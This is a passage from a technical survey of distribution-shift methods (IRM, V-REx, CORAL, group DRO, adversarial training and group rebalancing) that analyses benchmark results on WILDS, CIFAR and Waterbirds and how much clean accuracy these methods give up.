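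Telling the two apart requires the held-out environment. In Colored MNIST, both training environments favor color, so raising the weight of either pushes the model toward color and can improve accuracy on both. A developer who looked only at those two would diagnose under-training, because the damage appears only in the test environment. Developers often don't have data on which the unstable cue fails. If they know what the cue is, they can remove it from the inputs, as with the grayscale images, and train with ERM to estimate R₁ʳ directly.

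Model selection can also hide the accuracy lost to invariance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also tested V-REx on DomainBed, a suite for comparing such methods, and chose models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. On the suite's version of Colored MNIST, V-REx then scored 52.1%, IRM 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. The similar scores are unsurprising, because choosing models by accuracy in environments where color predicts the label tends to favor models that use color.

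The penalty strength needs its own series of runs because a penalty can remove stable features too. Wang and colleagues derived thresholds for this in a simple model. Their result applies to penalties such as CORAL's, which penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the features. The model stops using a feature once the penalty strength exceeds

λ_c = (a²/μ − μ) / γ

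Here a is how strongly the feature predicts the label, γ is how much it varies between environments, and μ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. With μ = 0.1, an unstable feature with a = 0.8 and γ = 1 disappears when the invariance penalty reaches a strength of 6.3. A nearly stable feature with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 remains until the strength reaches 24. Any invariance penalty between those strengths removes the unstable feature and keeps the nearly stable one.

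Even within that range, the penalty weakens the model's reliance on the nearly stable feature. With the remaining constant in the formula set to 1, the feature's coefficient falls from 0.40 without a penalty to 0.23 at a strength of 6.3. This loss is avoidable and comes on top of the price of invariance. Giving the original distribution more weight may not be the best way to repair it. Lowering the penalty toward the threshold, or collecting enough data to show that the feature is stable, seems more direct. If γ is exactly zero, the penalty doesn't affect the feature.

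### Accuracy lost without robustness gained

Some models lose accuracy on the original distribution without becoming more robust. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* how this can happen even when a model scores well on the IRM objective.

"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" studies data that combine invariant features with environmental features, whose class averages differ between environments. With linear models, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, some combination of environmental features can happen to have the same best classifier in all of them. A model that uses this combination then satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor. Images may well have hundreds of environmental features,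 but Camelyon17 has only three training environments, one for each hospital.

Their result for nonlinear models is more troubling. They constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data and, like the ERM solution, uses all the features elsewhere. Inputs outside the close region are so rare during training that they hardly affect the penalty. With 100 environmental features and a moderate boundary (ε = 2 in their theorem), such inputs make up at most about 4 in every million training examples. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every input falls outside the boundary, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features' relation to the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor gets about 97% of examples wrong.

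On the original distribution, this predictor loses as much accuracy as invariance requires. In distant environments, where giving up that accuracy was supposed to help, it has all of ERM's weaknesses. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that such a predictor exists and is nearly optimal under the penalized objective, but not that gradient descent finds it. The result is therefore better evidence about what a low IRM loss can guarantee than about what a particular network will learn.

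Another weakness of IRMv1 is that a low training loss is enough to make its penalty small, as *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proved in 2025. If the risks add up to at most δ, and L limits how fast the penalized derivative can change, then the squared derivative is at most 2Lδ in every environment. This is because when the derivative has size D, rescaling the output can lower the risk by at least D²/(2L), and since the risk can't be negative, it must be at least that large.

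A network that reaches a very low loss with the help of an unstable feature can therefore pass as invariant. The paper argues that this is most likely when the training environments are similar or the network has far more parameters than it needs. The bound is loose at moderate losses, though. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, it allows a squared derivative of up to 0.02, which gives a penalty of up to 200 when λ = 10,000. The penalty becomes negligible only when the loss is much closer to zero. The network is then accurate on the original distribution but not robust, and this would first become apparent in a new environment.

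V-REx struggles not only with unequal noise but also when environments contain different proportions of hard cases, as Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) showed in *Weighted Risk Invariance*. Suppose the best invariant model misdiagnoses 30% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers at every hospital. Its error is 20% at a hospital where half the patients smoke and 12% where a tenth do. The variance penalty penalizes the model for this difference, even though its predictions are equally valid at both hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that in such cases, methods of this type can fail to learn an invariant predictor even with unlimited data, while IRM does poorly with limited data. Their remedy is to reweight the examples before comparing the losses, which would give the hospitals a comparable mix of patients.

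Results on language are also modest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for this kind of shift, summarizes a 2021 case study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM gained little over ERM, and its performance depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the misleading correlation was.

### What happened on iWildCam

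The iWildCam results are a good test of these distinctions because *WILDS* reports scores on both the training cameras and new ones. The training set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras. One test set has photographs the same cameras took on other days, and another has photographs from 48 new cameras.

| Method on iWildCam | Macro F1, training cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
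| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 10.7 |
| Species weighted equally | 42.2 | 26.2 | 16.0 |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 13.6 |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 7.3 |

IRM and group DRO did worse than ERM on both sets of cameras. The price of invariance can't be the whole explanation, since a model that had successfully dropped unstable cues should have done better on the new cameras. IRM also had the smallest gap between its scores on the two sets, but a small gap is poor evidence of robustness, because a model that does equally badly on both sets has no gap.

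The methods also sampled the data differently. According to WILDS's *Get started*, the standard data loader for ERM shuffles all the examples together, while the group loader picks groups with equal probability by default. In the benchmark's experiments, CORAL, IRM and group DRO sampled cameras uniformly, regardless of how many photographs each camera had. For CORAL and IRM, each batch came from only a few cameras, with eight photographs per camera by default.

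Under uniform sampling, a photograph from a camera with n photographs counts 534/n times as much as under ERM, because the average training camera has 534. Each photograph counts about a ninth as much if its camera has 5,000, and 2.75 times as much if its camera has 194, the median for the full dataset. CORAL and IRM therefore added their penalties to an average that already differed from ERM's, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

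CORAL is a partial control because it used the same sampling as IRM. It lost 3.5 points on the training cameras, while IRM lost 24.6, so sampling alone probably did not cause IRM's loss. *WILDS* suggests that the usual estimate of IRM's penalty is too low when the examples come from small environments, but says that this needs further investigation. If so, the faulty estimate would be the cause, and putting more weight on the original distribution would not correct it.

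On average accuracy, group DRO appears to trade a small loss on the training cameras (71.6%, against 75.7% for ERM) for a small gain on new ones (72.7%, against 71.6%), although the gain is well within the variation between runs. Its macro F1 on new cameras was no higher than ERM's.

Uneven sampling can't explain the lower accuracy on RxRx1. The task is to identify which genetic treatment a cell received. The environments are 33 experimental batches of almost equal size, so uniform sampling barely changes their weights. Group DRO still had lower accuracy than ERM, with 28.1% against 35.9% on the training batches and 23.0% against 29.9% on new ones. IRM reached only 9.9% and 8.2%. The batches differ in cell type, and models do worst on a type found in just three of the 33. Group DRO probably moved much of its weight to a few hard batches, at the expense of the rest.

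The one clear success was on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the test groups also appear in training. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% with ERM to 70.0% with group DRO. IRM reached 66.3% and CORAL 65.6%, but *WILDS* attributes their gains to the extra sampling of the minority group, not to their penalties.

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, later read the benchmark as evidence of avoidable loss. They pointed out that the risk in a new environment is the risk in the training environments plus the gap between the two, so narrowing the gap helps only if the training risk rises by less than the gap shrinks. On iWildCam, CORAL lost 3.5 points on the training cameras but narrowed the gap by 5.3, for a net gain of 1.8 on new cameras. IRM narrowed the gap by 8.7 points but lost 24.6 on the training cameras. CORAL had a smaller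 gap than ERM on seven of the nine datasets where they could compare the two methods, but ERM performed better on the shifted data on seven of the nine.

Sener and Koltun reduce the penalty only through updates that still lead to a minimum of the training loss. They applied this to CORAL, V-REx and a third method, and report significant improvements on the shifted data. If some of the training loss can be removed while performance on new environments improves, invariance did not require that loss.

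They limit the claim to problems where the training environments and the new ones don't compete. When the training data contain a strong misleading cue, they say, generalization requires a higher training risk. This is true of Colored MNIST, where their method would still use the color. They place the WILDS datasets among the problems without this conflict because they think one model could solve all the environments. That may be slightly too generous for iWildCam. Each camera has its own background and its own usual animals, so recognizing the background helps at a familiar camera and can mislead at a new one. A few points of CORAL's loss on the training cameras could well come from ignoring the background.

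## Unperturbed images as one domain among several attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, allows a cleaner comparison than iWildCam. Each attacked image has an unperturbed original with the same label, so developers can add or remove the original distribution without changing the mix of classes.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the pixels in several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it brings the image back within a set limit. A common limit is 8/255, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Standard adversarial training uses the objective

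minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the change to the image, f the model and ℓ the loss. The unperturbed image is one of the allowed choices (δ = 0), but it almost never has the highest loss, so its weight is practically zero, as under group DRO.

Even so, accuracy on unperturbed images, called *clean accuracy*, stays fairly high. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) report clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, of 95.1% after ordinary training and 84.1% after training only on images attacked at 8/255. Training on attacked images therefore teaches a model most of what it needs to classify unperturbed ones, and the dispute is about the 11-point drop in clean accuracy.

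*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes two well-known explanations for the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images. One is that accuracy and robustness conflict under certain data distributions. The other is that ordinary classifiers rely on features that predict the label well but that small perturbations can change. If either is right, much of the loss comes from making the classifier invariant to perturbations.

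### V-REx across attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained models against several types of attack at once. This usually added 5–10% to the error, compared with models trained against each attack individually. One of their methods averages the loss over the attacks, and Ibrahim and colleagues added the V-REx penalty to it.

The experiments used two sets of four domains. The first had the unperturbed images, PGD with a limit on the largest pixel change, and the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. The second had the unperturbed images and three versions of PGD that measure the size of the change differently. The models were a small three-layer network for MNIST (the original black-and-white digits) and ResNet-18, a common image network, for CIFAR-10.

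The penalty started only after accuracy on the training domains had leveled off or peaked. On MNIST with the first set of domains, it started at epoch 726 of 1,125, and the model without the penalty trained for the same total time. In the tuned CIFAR-10 runs, it started at epoch 50, before the learning rate dropped, because starting it after the drop generally worked worse.

The table compares each baseline with and without V-REx. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the test set. For each dataset, Ibrahim and colleagues left out one attack that defeated nearly every model.

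| Dataset and baseline | Clean accuracy, without → with V-REx | All attacks together, without → with V-REx |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average over first set | 99.0% → 90.0% | 3.4% → 25.9% |
| MNIST, average over second set | 98.8% → 87.3% | 1.2% → 8.1% |
| MNIST, MSD | 88.4% → 90.2% | 0.6% → 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 tuned, average over first set | 80.0% → 76.8% | 14.2% → 23.5% |
| CIFAR-10 tuned, MSD | 78.6% → 77.4% | 16.5% → 19.6% |
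| CIFAR-10 untuned, average over first set | 80.9% → 75.1% | 9.4% → 17.9% |
| CIFAR-10 untuned, average over second set | 82.8% → 79.0% | 7.7% → 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10 untuned, MSD | 76.3% → 75.1% | 10.3% → 16.1% |

On MNIST, giving unperturbed digits less weight did not by itself lower clean accuracy. A network trained only on those digits reached 98.1%, and the plain average, which gives them a quarter of the weight, reached 99.0%. The nine-point drop appeared only with the penalty. On CIFAR-10 without tuning, both changes lowered clean accuracy, from 87.6% to 80.9% under the plain average and then to 75.1% under V-REx.

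The penalty probably made the weight on the unperturbed images negative, rather than only reducing it. Ibrahim and colleagues generally set β to 10, and at that value the weight turns negative once the loss on those images is about 0.05 below the average. They report that the average loss was roughly 10 to 30 times the variance when the penalty started. With that much variance, the easiest domain has a negative weight unless the average loss is already below about 0.23.

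Whether the lost accuracy brought any benefit depends on which attacks one tests. On MNIST, accuracy against the training attacks together rose only from 63.2% to 63.4%, and almost all the benefit was on attacks the model had not trained on. As with Colored MNIST, a developer who tested only the training domains could have mistaken the drop in accuracy for under-training. On CIFAR-10, the benefit extended to the training attacks, where accuracy doubled from 14.5% to 29.2%.

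Tuning avoided some of the loss in clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 runs without tuning, V-REx lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points. With weight decay and a tuned learning-rate schedule, the drop was 3.2 points, and the tuned V-REx model did better than the untuned one both on unperturbed images and against all attacks. Neither change deliberately gave the unperturbed images more weight.

An appendix examines the effect of β on CIFAR-10 models that were not well tuned. A larger β improved accuracy against the strongest attacks, while a smaller β gave better accuracy on unperturbed images and against weaker attacks. This looks like a real trade-off, but varying β is a poor way to measure under-training because it changes the weight of every domain at once.

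The number of images per domain also seems to matter. In preliminary runs, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned each image to one random domain instead of computing its loss in all four, and robustness fell significantly. Each domain's expected weight is the same either way, but with random assignment, a batch of 128 images gives each domain about 32 examples per update instead of 128.

### A baseline with no unperturbed images

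The MSD rows in the table look like a counterexample. MSD (multi-steepest descent) is a single attack that uses the most damaging of the three PGD versions at every step. Training on MSD alone includes no separate domain of unperturbed images. V-REx requires several domains, so adding it meant including those images again. If giving them zero weight had caused the drop in clean accuracy, including them should have raised it. Clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points on MNIST but fell by 1.2 on CIFAR-10, with and without tuning.

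Neither result isolates the effect of the weight. The "MSD plus V-REx" model is an MSD model that continues training on the second set of domains, so it also trains on three separate attacks with a variance penalty. On MNIST it improved almost everywhere, and accuracy against one PGD version rose from 19.3% to 67.4%, which suggests that the baseline was poor. The penalty was also weaker on MNIST, with β = 4.

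On MNIST, Ibrahim and colleagues first trained the networks on unperturbed digits alone. The MSD baseline then trained only on attacked digits and ended at 88.4% clean accuracy. The baseline that averaged over unperturbed digits and the three PGD versions ended at 98.8%, and was also more accurate against those three attacks together (55.5% versus 19.3%). Here, keeping the original distribution in the loss preserved about ten points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness, as we would expect from under-training. Adding V-REx to the MSD model recovered less than a fifth of that difference.

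On CIFAR-10 without tuning, the same comparison shows a trade-off. The average had higher clean accuracy than MSD (82.8% versus 76.3%) but lower accuracy against the three attacks (32.3% versus 37.9%). The baselines also differ in how they combine the attacks, so the weight on unperturbed images may not explain the whole difference on either dataset.

### Sampling unperturbed images more often and conditioning on attack strength

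Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network changes both how often the model trains on unperturbed images and what the model knows about its input. It trains on attacks of different strengths, with limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 over 255, and treats the unperturbed images as strength zero. If there are N nonzero strengths, the probability of drawing an unperturbed image is

p = M / (M + N)

and each nonzero strength has probability 1/(M + N). The developer chooses M. With N = 4, M = 1 gives all five levels the same 20% share, and M = 4 gives the unperturbed images half the training draws and each attack strength 12.5%.

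The network also takes the strength ε as an input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of features h, which become

(1 + Γ(ε)) · h + B(ε)

With this *conditioning*, the same image can lead to different predictions depending on the attack strength the model expects. Conditioning increases the number of parameters by 4.6%. The learned adjustments are small, and in every layer the average scale factor changes by less than 0.04 between strength zero and 8/255.

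Hou and Liu varied M on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10. The columns show percent accuracy on unperturbed images and under PGD at each strength, when the network is given the true strength.

| Dataset and network | M | Unperturbed share | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 20% | 92.08 | 86.44 | 80.44 | 66.69 | 43.45 |
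| | 2 | 33% | 92.77 | 87.01 | 80.58 | 66.83 | 44.85 |
| | 3 | 43% | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| | 4 | 50% | 93.62 | 87.11 | 80.30 | 66.23 | 44.23 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 1 | 20% | 94.19 | 88.98 | 82.62 | 69.40 | 48.27 |
| | 2 | 33% | 94.56 | 88.49 | 82.32 | 68.87 | 46.63 |
| | 3 | 43% | 94.35 | 88.21 | 81.06 | 66.98 | 45.36 |
| | 4 | 50% | 94.91 | 87.99 | 80.76 | 66.15 | 43.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 | 20% | 64.49 | 55.59 | 47.40 | 34.48 | 17.95 |
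| | 2 | 33% | 66.22 | 56.44 | 47.95 | 34.19 | 17.57 |
| | 3 | 43% | 67.97 | 57.28 | 47.92 | 34.19 | 18.18 |
| | 4 | 50% | 68.68 | 57.08 | 47.59 | 34.25 | 17.99 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 1 | 20% | 73.31 | 62.73 | 53.81 | 38.79 | 21.81 |
| | 2 | 33% | 74.86 | 62.57 | 52.70 | 38.42 | 21.50 |
| | 3 | 43% | 75.42 | 62.73 | 52.12 | 37.76 | 22.21 |
| | 4 | 50% | 76.52 | 61.85 | 51.28 | 37.71 | 21.14 |

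With ResNet-18, a larger share of unperturbed images appears to correct under-training. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises by 4.2 points between M = 1 and M = 4, while accuracy at 8/255 stays the same. On CIFAR-10, both accuracies are higher at M = 3 than at M = 1. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, however, clean accuracy rises by 0.7 points but accuracy at 8/255 falls by 4.6 points.

If a lack of capacity caused the trade-off, one would expect the opposite, since the larger network has more capacity. One possible reason is that the attacks are drawn less often in training as unperturbed images are drawn more often, so the strongest attack may be under-trained at M = 4. The CIFAR-100 figures for ResNet-18 also need some caution, because the main results list 70.7% clean accuracy for that combination, which none of the four ablation settings reaches.

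Separating the effects of sampling and conditioning requires an unconditioned network, and Hou and Liu trained one on uniformly drawn strengths. The table compares it with their other ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks at 8/255 only | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| Uniform strengths, no conditioning | 87.59% | 39.21% |
| Conditioned, M = 1 | 92.08% | 43.45% |
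| Conditioned, M = 3 | 93.85% | 45.16% |
| Conditioned, M = 3, always told 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

The conditioned model with M = 3 is 6.3 points more accurate on unperturbed images than the model without conditioning. Going from M = 1 to M = 3 changes only the sampling and accounts for 1.8 of those points. The other 4.5 would be the effect of conditioning if the M = 1 model and the unconditioned model drew attack strengths in the same way, but Hou and Liu don't specify the range of their uniform baseline. If the baseline drew from the same five levels, its sampling matches M = 1 exactly. If it drew from the whole interval between 0 and 8/255, it almost never trained on an unperturbed image, and its average attack was stronger (4/255 instead of 3/255). Some of the 4.5 points would then also come from sampling. An unconditioned model with M = 3 would show how much of the gain comes from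 conditioning.

The last row gives cleaner evidence, because it uses the same trained network and changes only the perturbation strength supplied as input. Clean accuracy falls from 93.9% to 87.4%, about the level of the model without conditioning. So most of the improvement depends on an input that correctly identifies the image as unperturbed. Conditioning mainly removes the requirement that one set of predictions serve every strength, rather than reducing the accuracy lost to invariance.

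A defender does not know the strength of an attack in advance. When the network was set for unperturbed images but received images attacked at 8/255, its accuracy was 11.7%. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the method needs the attack strength as an input, and they leave the case where it is unknown to later work. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020) had conditioned a network on the relative weight of accuracy and robustness, which the user can set at test time. The user does not need to know the attack but still has to choose the weight.

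The robustness results also look worse under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks, including one that doesn't use the model's gradients. At 8/255, the conditioned ResNet-18 had 25.3% accuracy, against 31.3% for the model trained only at that strength. The conditioned WideResNet had 24.5%, against 37.5% for its specialized counterpart. Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the specialized models under all three attacks they tested, but both conditioned networks did worse here. The ablation over M used PGD, so it doesn't rule out that the extra unperturbed images reduced robustness against AutoAttack.

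Results were less favorable still on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The conditioned ResNet-18 reached 55.0% clean accuracy, compared with 60.4% for ordinary training. The WideResNet's clean accuracy was 68.5%, close to the 69.8% for ordinary training, but it scored only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialized model.

### Keeping a clean loss in the objective

A more direct way to give unperturbed images weight is to add their loss to the objective. TRADES, a widely used method from 2019, does this. In the form given by *SORA* (2026), it is

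minimize over θ: average of [ ℓ(f(x), y) + b · max over allowed δ of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. *SORA* sets b to 6 on CIFAR-10. TRADES can have lower clean accuracy than training on attacked images alone, even though the correct label y appears only in its clean loss. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, report 82.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 83.9% for standard adversarial training. Hou and Liu found a similar difference. With a different setting, their TRADES model reached 91.5% on unperturbed images but only 3.3% under attacks of size 8/255.

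The second term explains how this can happen. It lowers the divergence partly by moving predictions on attacked images toward those on the originals, and partly by moving predictions on the originals toward those on attacked images. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, studied this in an objective with a clean loss, an adversarial loss and a penalty on the distance between the internal features of the original and attacked images. The ordinary penalty's gradient opposed the classification gradient for more than 40% of the parameters. They then blocked the part of the penalty's gradient that moves the original images' features toward the attacked ones.

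Waseda and colleagues also changed batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the batch. Unperturbed and attacked images have different averages, so normalizing them together suits neither. The researchers normalized the two separately during training. At test time, they used the normalization for attacked images on all inputs, so there is no need to detect whether an image has been attacked.

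With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two changes together raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.5% to 49.3%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.0% and AutoAttack accuracy from 19.7% to 22.3%. Training already included the clean loss before these changes, so the gains are good evidence that some of the lost accuracy was avoidable and that a low weight on the clean loss did not cause it. Blocking part of the penalty without the other change raised the cosine between the two gradients from 0.06 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell slightly to 82.5%, so agreement between gradients is evidently not enough to predict accuracy.

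*RAMP* (2024) instead compares the model updates from ordinary and adversarial training layer by layer, and adds the useful part of the ordinary update to the adversarial one. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adversarial training alone.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, kept a clean loss over the whole batch but attacked only a quarter of the images:

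loss = (average loss on the attacked images) + λ · (average clean loss on the whole batch)

When they mostly attacked images close to the model's decision boundary, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.7% from attacking every image. Accuracy under PGD was also higher, at 40.3% compared with 38.0%. But when they attacked a random quarter of the images, clean accuracy was only 71.3%. A clean loss over every image was therefore not enough to protect clean accuracy, which differed by eight points depending on how they chose the images to attack.

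Ye and colleagues don't give the value of λ, so the weight on the clean loss is unknown. Their attack may also have been weak, since their model without adversarial training still classified 11.6% of attacked images correctly, while Hou and Liu's scored zero at the same limit.

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2026) comes closer to varying only the share of unperturbed images. The method estimates which directions of change keep an image looking like natural data. It trains on the attacked version when enough of the perturbation lies in those directions, and on the original otherwise.

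| Share of each batch left unperturbed (CIFAR-10) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.53% | 35.89% |
| 25% | 82.14% | 36.79% |
| 50% | 83.47% | 36.58% |

Clean accuracy rises with the share, and robustness doesn't fall. By the test in the previous section, this suggests under-training, although the attacks available for checking are much like those used in training. The effect is also modest. Ordinary training reached 90.7% clean accuracy in the same setup, so raising the share closed about 2 points of the 9-point gap.

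The share of images left unperturbed can't be the whole explanation either. On synthetic data, Yi and colleagues compared their rule with its reverse, which left the same number of images unperturbed but chose the opposite ones. In one setting, the original rule gave 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, and the reverse gave 91.9% and 57.5%. A control on CIFAR-10 that left a random half of the images unperturbed would show how much the share contributes on its own.

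In text, too much adversarial data can hurt even when the original data remain the majority. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports on a 14-million-parameter language model trained to answer questions about a passage. The attack adds a distracting sentence to the passage. The model answered 63.5% of the ordinary questions exactly right when 10% of its training examples were adversarial, and 62.9% when 20% were. At 20%, it scored 66.6% on the attacked questions, up from 54.0% without adversarial training. Beyond 20%, performance fell sharply, which the paper attributes to the model's small size. The model may also have learned to recognize the form of the distraction, since at 20% it already did better on the attacked questions than on the ordinary ones.

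### Features that adversarial training fails to learn

Zhou and Pei argue that part of the drop in clean accuracy comes from features that adversarial training finds hard to learn. In their simplified model, each class has two features. Both appear in 60% of the class's images, only the first in 20%, and only the second in 20%. A network learns one feature before the other, say the first. In ordinary training, learning the second always helps, because it lets the network classify the remaining 20%.

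Learning the second feature can increase the average error under attack. The new feature is still easy to attack, so an image that shows both features now gives the attacker two weaknesses to exploit. With the values in their example, the change on images with both features raises the average error under attack by about 0.19, while the change on images that show the second feature alone lowers it by only 0.04. Adversarial training therefore does not reward learning the second feature, although it would be useful on unperturbed images.

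This would be under-training in the strict sense. Learning the feature lowers the clean error by 0.2 and raises the error under attack by 0.15, so it would be worth learning here if the clean loss had about three quarters of the adversarial loss's weight. The obstacle is also temporary, because learning the second feature would reduce both errors if further adversarial training made it as hard to attack as the first. The real proportions of such features are unknown, so the example shows only that the mechanism is possible.

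Their remedy starts from a model trained on unperturbed images and uses that model's softened predictions as the labels for attacked images. The version without a consistency term reached 86.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 83.9% for standard adversarial training, and 50.0% AutoAttack accuracy, against 43.8%. After the initial phase, this version has no loss term for unperturbed images. Better starting parameters and labels can therefore recover some of the missing accuracy without a continuing weight on the original distribution.

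Other images seem to offer less room for improvement. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often models misclassified them during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7% but raised accuracy under attack from 51.8% to 53.4%. Removing the easiest 10,000 left clean accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy under attack to 49.7%.

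Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training only memorizes the hard images. When they left the hardest 5,000 out of training, the model classified none of them correctly under attack. Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 alone gave 77.6% clean accuracy, so those images contain useful information. Adversarial training on the same 10,000 gave 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% accuracy under attack, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

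Giving these images extra weight would probably raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness. But removing them lowered clean accuracy more than necessary. When Lee and colleagues kept the hard images and softened their labels, so that training pushed the model less toward full confidence on them, robustness improved about as much as it had with removal, and clean accuracy fell only marginally.

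## Sampling more often, weighting the loss, or discarding data

Hou and Liu (2026) gave unperturbed images a larger share of training by sampling them more often, and TRADES gives them their own loss term. When the environments are groups within one dataset, developers can do either for small groups or discard data from the large ones. Each method can give every group an equal share of the training signal, but the resulting models differ, sometimes by a lot.

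### Three ways to balance the groups

Suppose a dataset has n examples in G groups, with n_g examples in group g.

**Upsampling** means drawing examples from small groups more often. For each place in a batch, the training program picks a group at random and then one of that group's examples, so each group appears equally often on average. An example from a small group can come up many times before the program has drawn every example from a large one.

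**Upweighting** means drawing examples uniformly from the whole dataset and multiplying each example's loss by a fixed weight for its group, w_g = n/(G · n_g). The weights average 1 over the dataset, so the updates stay about the same size overall.

**Subsampling** means randomly discarding examples from the larger groups before training, until every group is the same size as the smallest. Training then uses the ordinary average loss.

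LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that papers use these names inconsistently. For instance, Idrissi and colleagues call upsampling "reweighting".

Upsampling and upweighting agree in expectation. Under upsampling, the program draws a given example from group g with probability 1/(G · n_g). Under upweighting, the probability is 1/n, but the program multiplies the gradient by n/(G · n_g), and the product is the same. Either way, the expected gradient is

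(1/G) Σ_g ∇R_g

so every group has an effective weight of 1/G.

They differ in how much the gradient varies from one draw to the next. Let s_g be the average squared length of the gradients of single examples in group g. The expected squared length for one draw is then

upsampling: (1/G) Σ_g s_g

upweighting: (1/G) Σ_g w_g · s_g

The variance is this quantity minus the squared length of the expected gradient, which is the same for both methods. Small groups have large constants w_g, so upweighting is usually noisier. Most of its updates contain no examples from the rarest group, and a few contain one such example with a very large weighted gradient.

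### The Waterbirds calculation

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) describe Waterbirds as having 4,795 training images, with the smallest group being 56 waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues' table has the same four group counts but appears to swap land and water throughout, which would make those 56 images landbirds on water. The group names below follow the original description, as do those used by LaBonte and colleagues.

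| Group | Images | Natural share | Share after balancing | Weight per image | Images left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 25% | 0.34 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 25% | 1.13 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 25% | 6.51 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 25% | 21.41 | 56 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 100% | | 224 |

Upweighting makes the loss on each image of a waterbird on land count about 62 times as much as the loss on each image of a landbird on land. Upsampling draws the waterbird image about 62 times as often instead.

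A weighted average is less precise than an ordinary average over the same number of examples, because a few examples dominate it. The *effective sample size* measures this loss of precision. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

(Σw)² / Σw²

When all groups have the same total weight, this simplifies to G² / Σ_g (1/n_g). If losses vary equally within each group, equal weights reduce the effective sample size for Waterbirds from 4,795 to 16 / (1/3,498 + 1/184 + 1/56 + 1/1,057), or about 652. Upsampling gives the same figure, since drawing a photograph 21 times adds no more information than drawing it once. Subsampling leaves 224 images and discards 98% of the landbirds on land.

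Adding waterbirds on land would help most, because the term for the 56 already in the data makes up almost three quarters of the sum in the formula. Another 56 would raise the effective sample size to about 1,026, whereas adding any number of landbirds on land could raise it only to 660.

If gradients are about equally large in all four groups, the effective sample size also gives the difference in gradient noise. The expected squared length of one sampled example's weighted gradient is 4,795/652, or 7.3 times, as large with upweighting as with upsampling. When the average gradient is small compared with the variation around it, a batch of 128 images with upweighting is about as noisy as a batch of 17 with upsampling. Upweighting draws batches uniformly, so a batch of 32 has no waterbird on land 69% of the time. Upweighting would be less noisy than upsampling only if squared gradients were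 about 40 times as large for landbirds on land as for the other groups. That seems unlikely, since landbirds on land are the largest group and models usually do best on the largest group.

### Why weights can lose their effect

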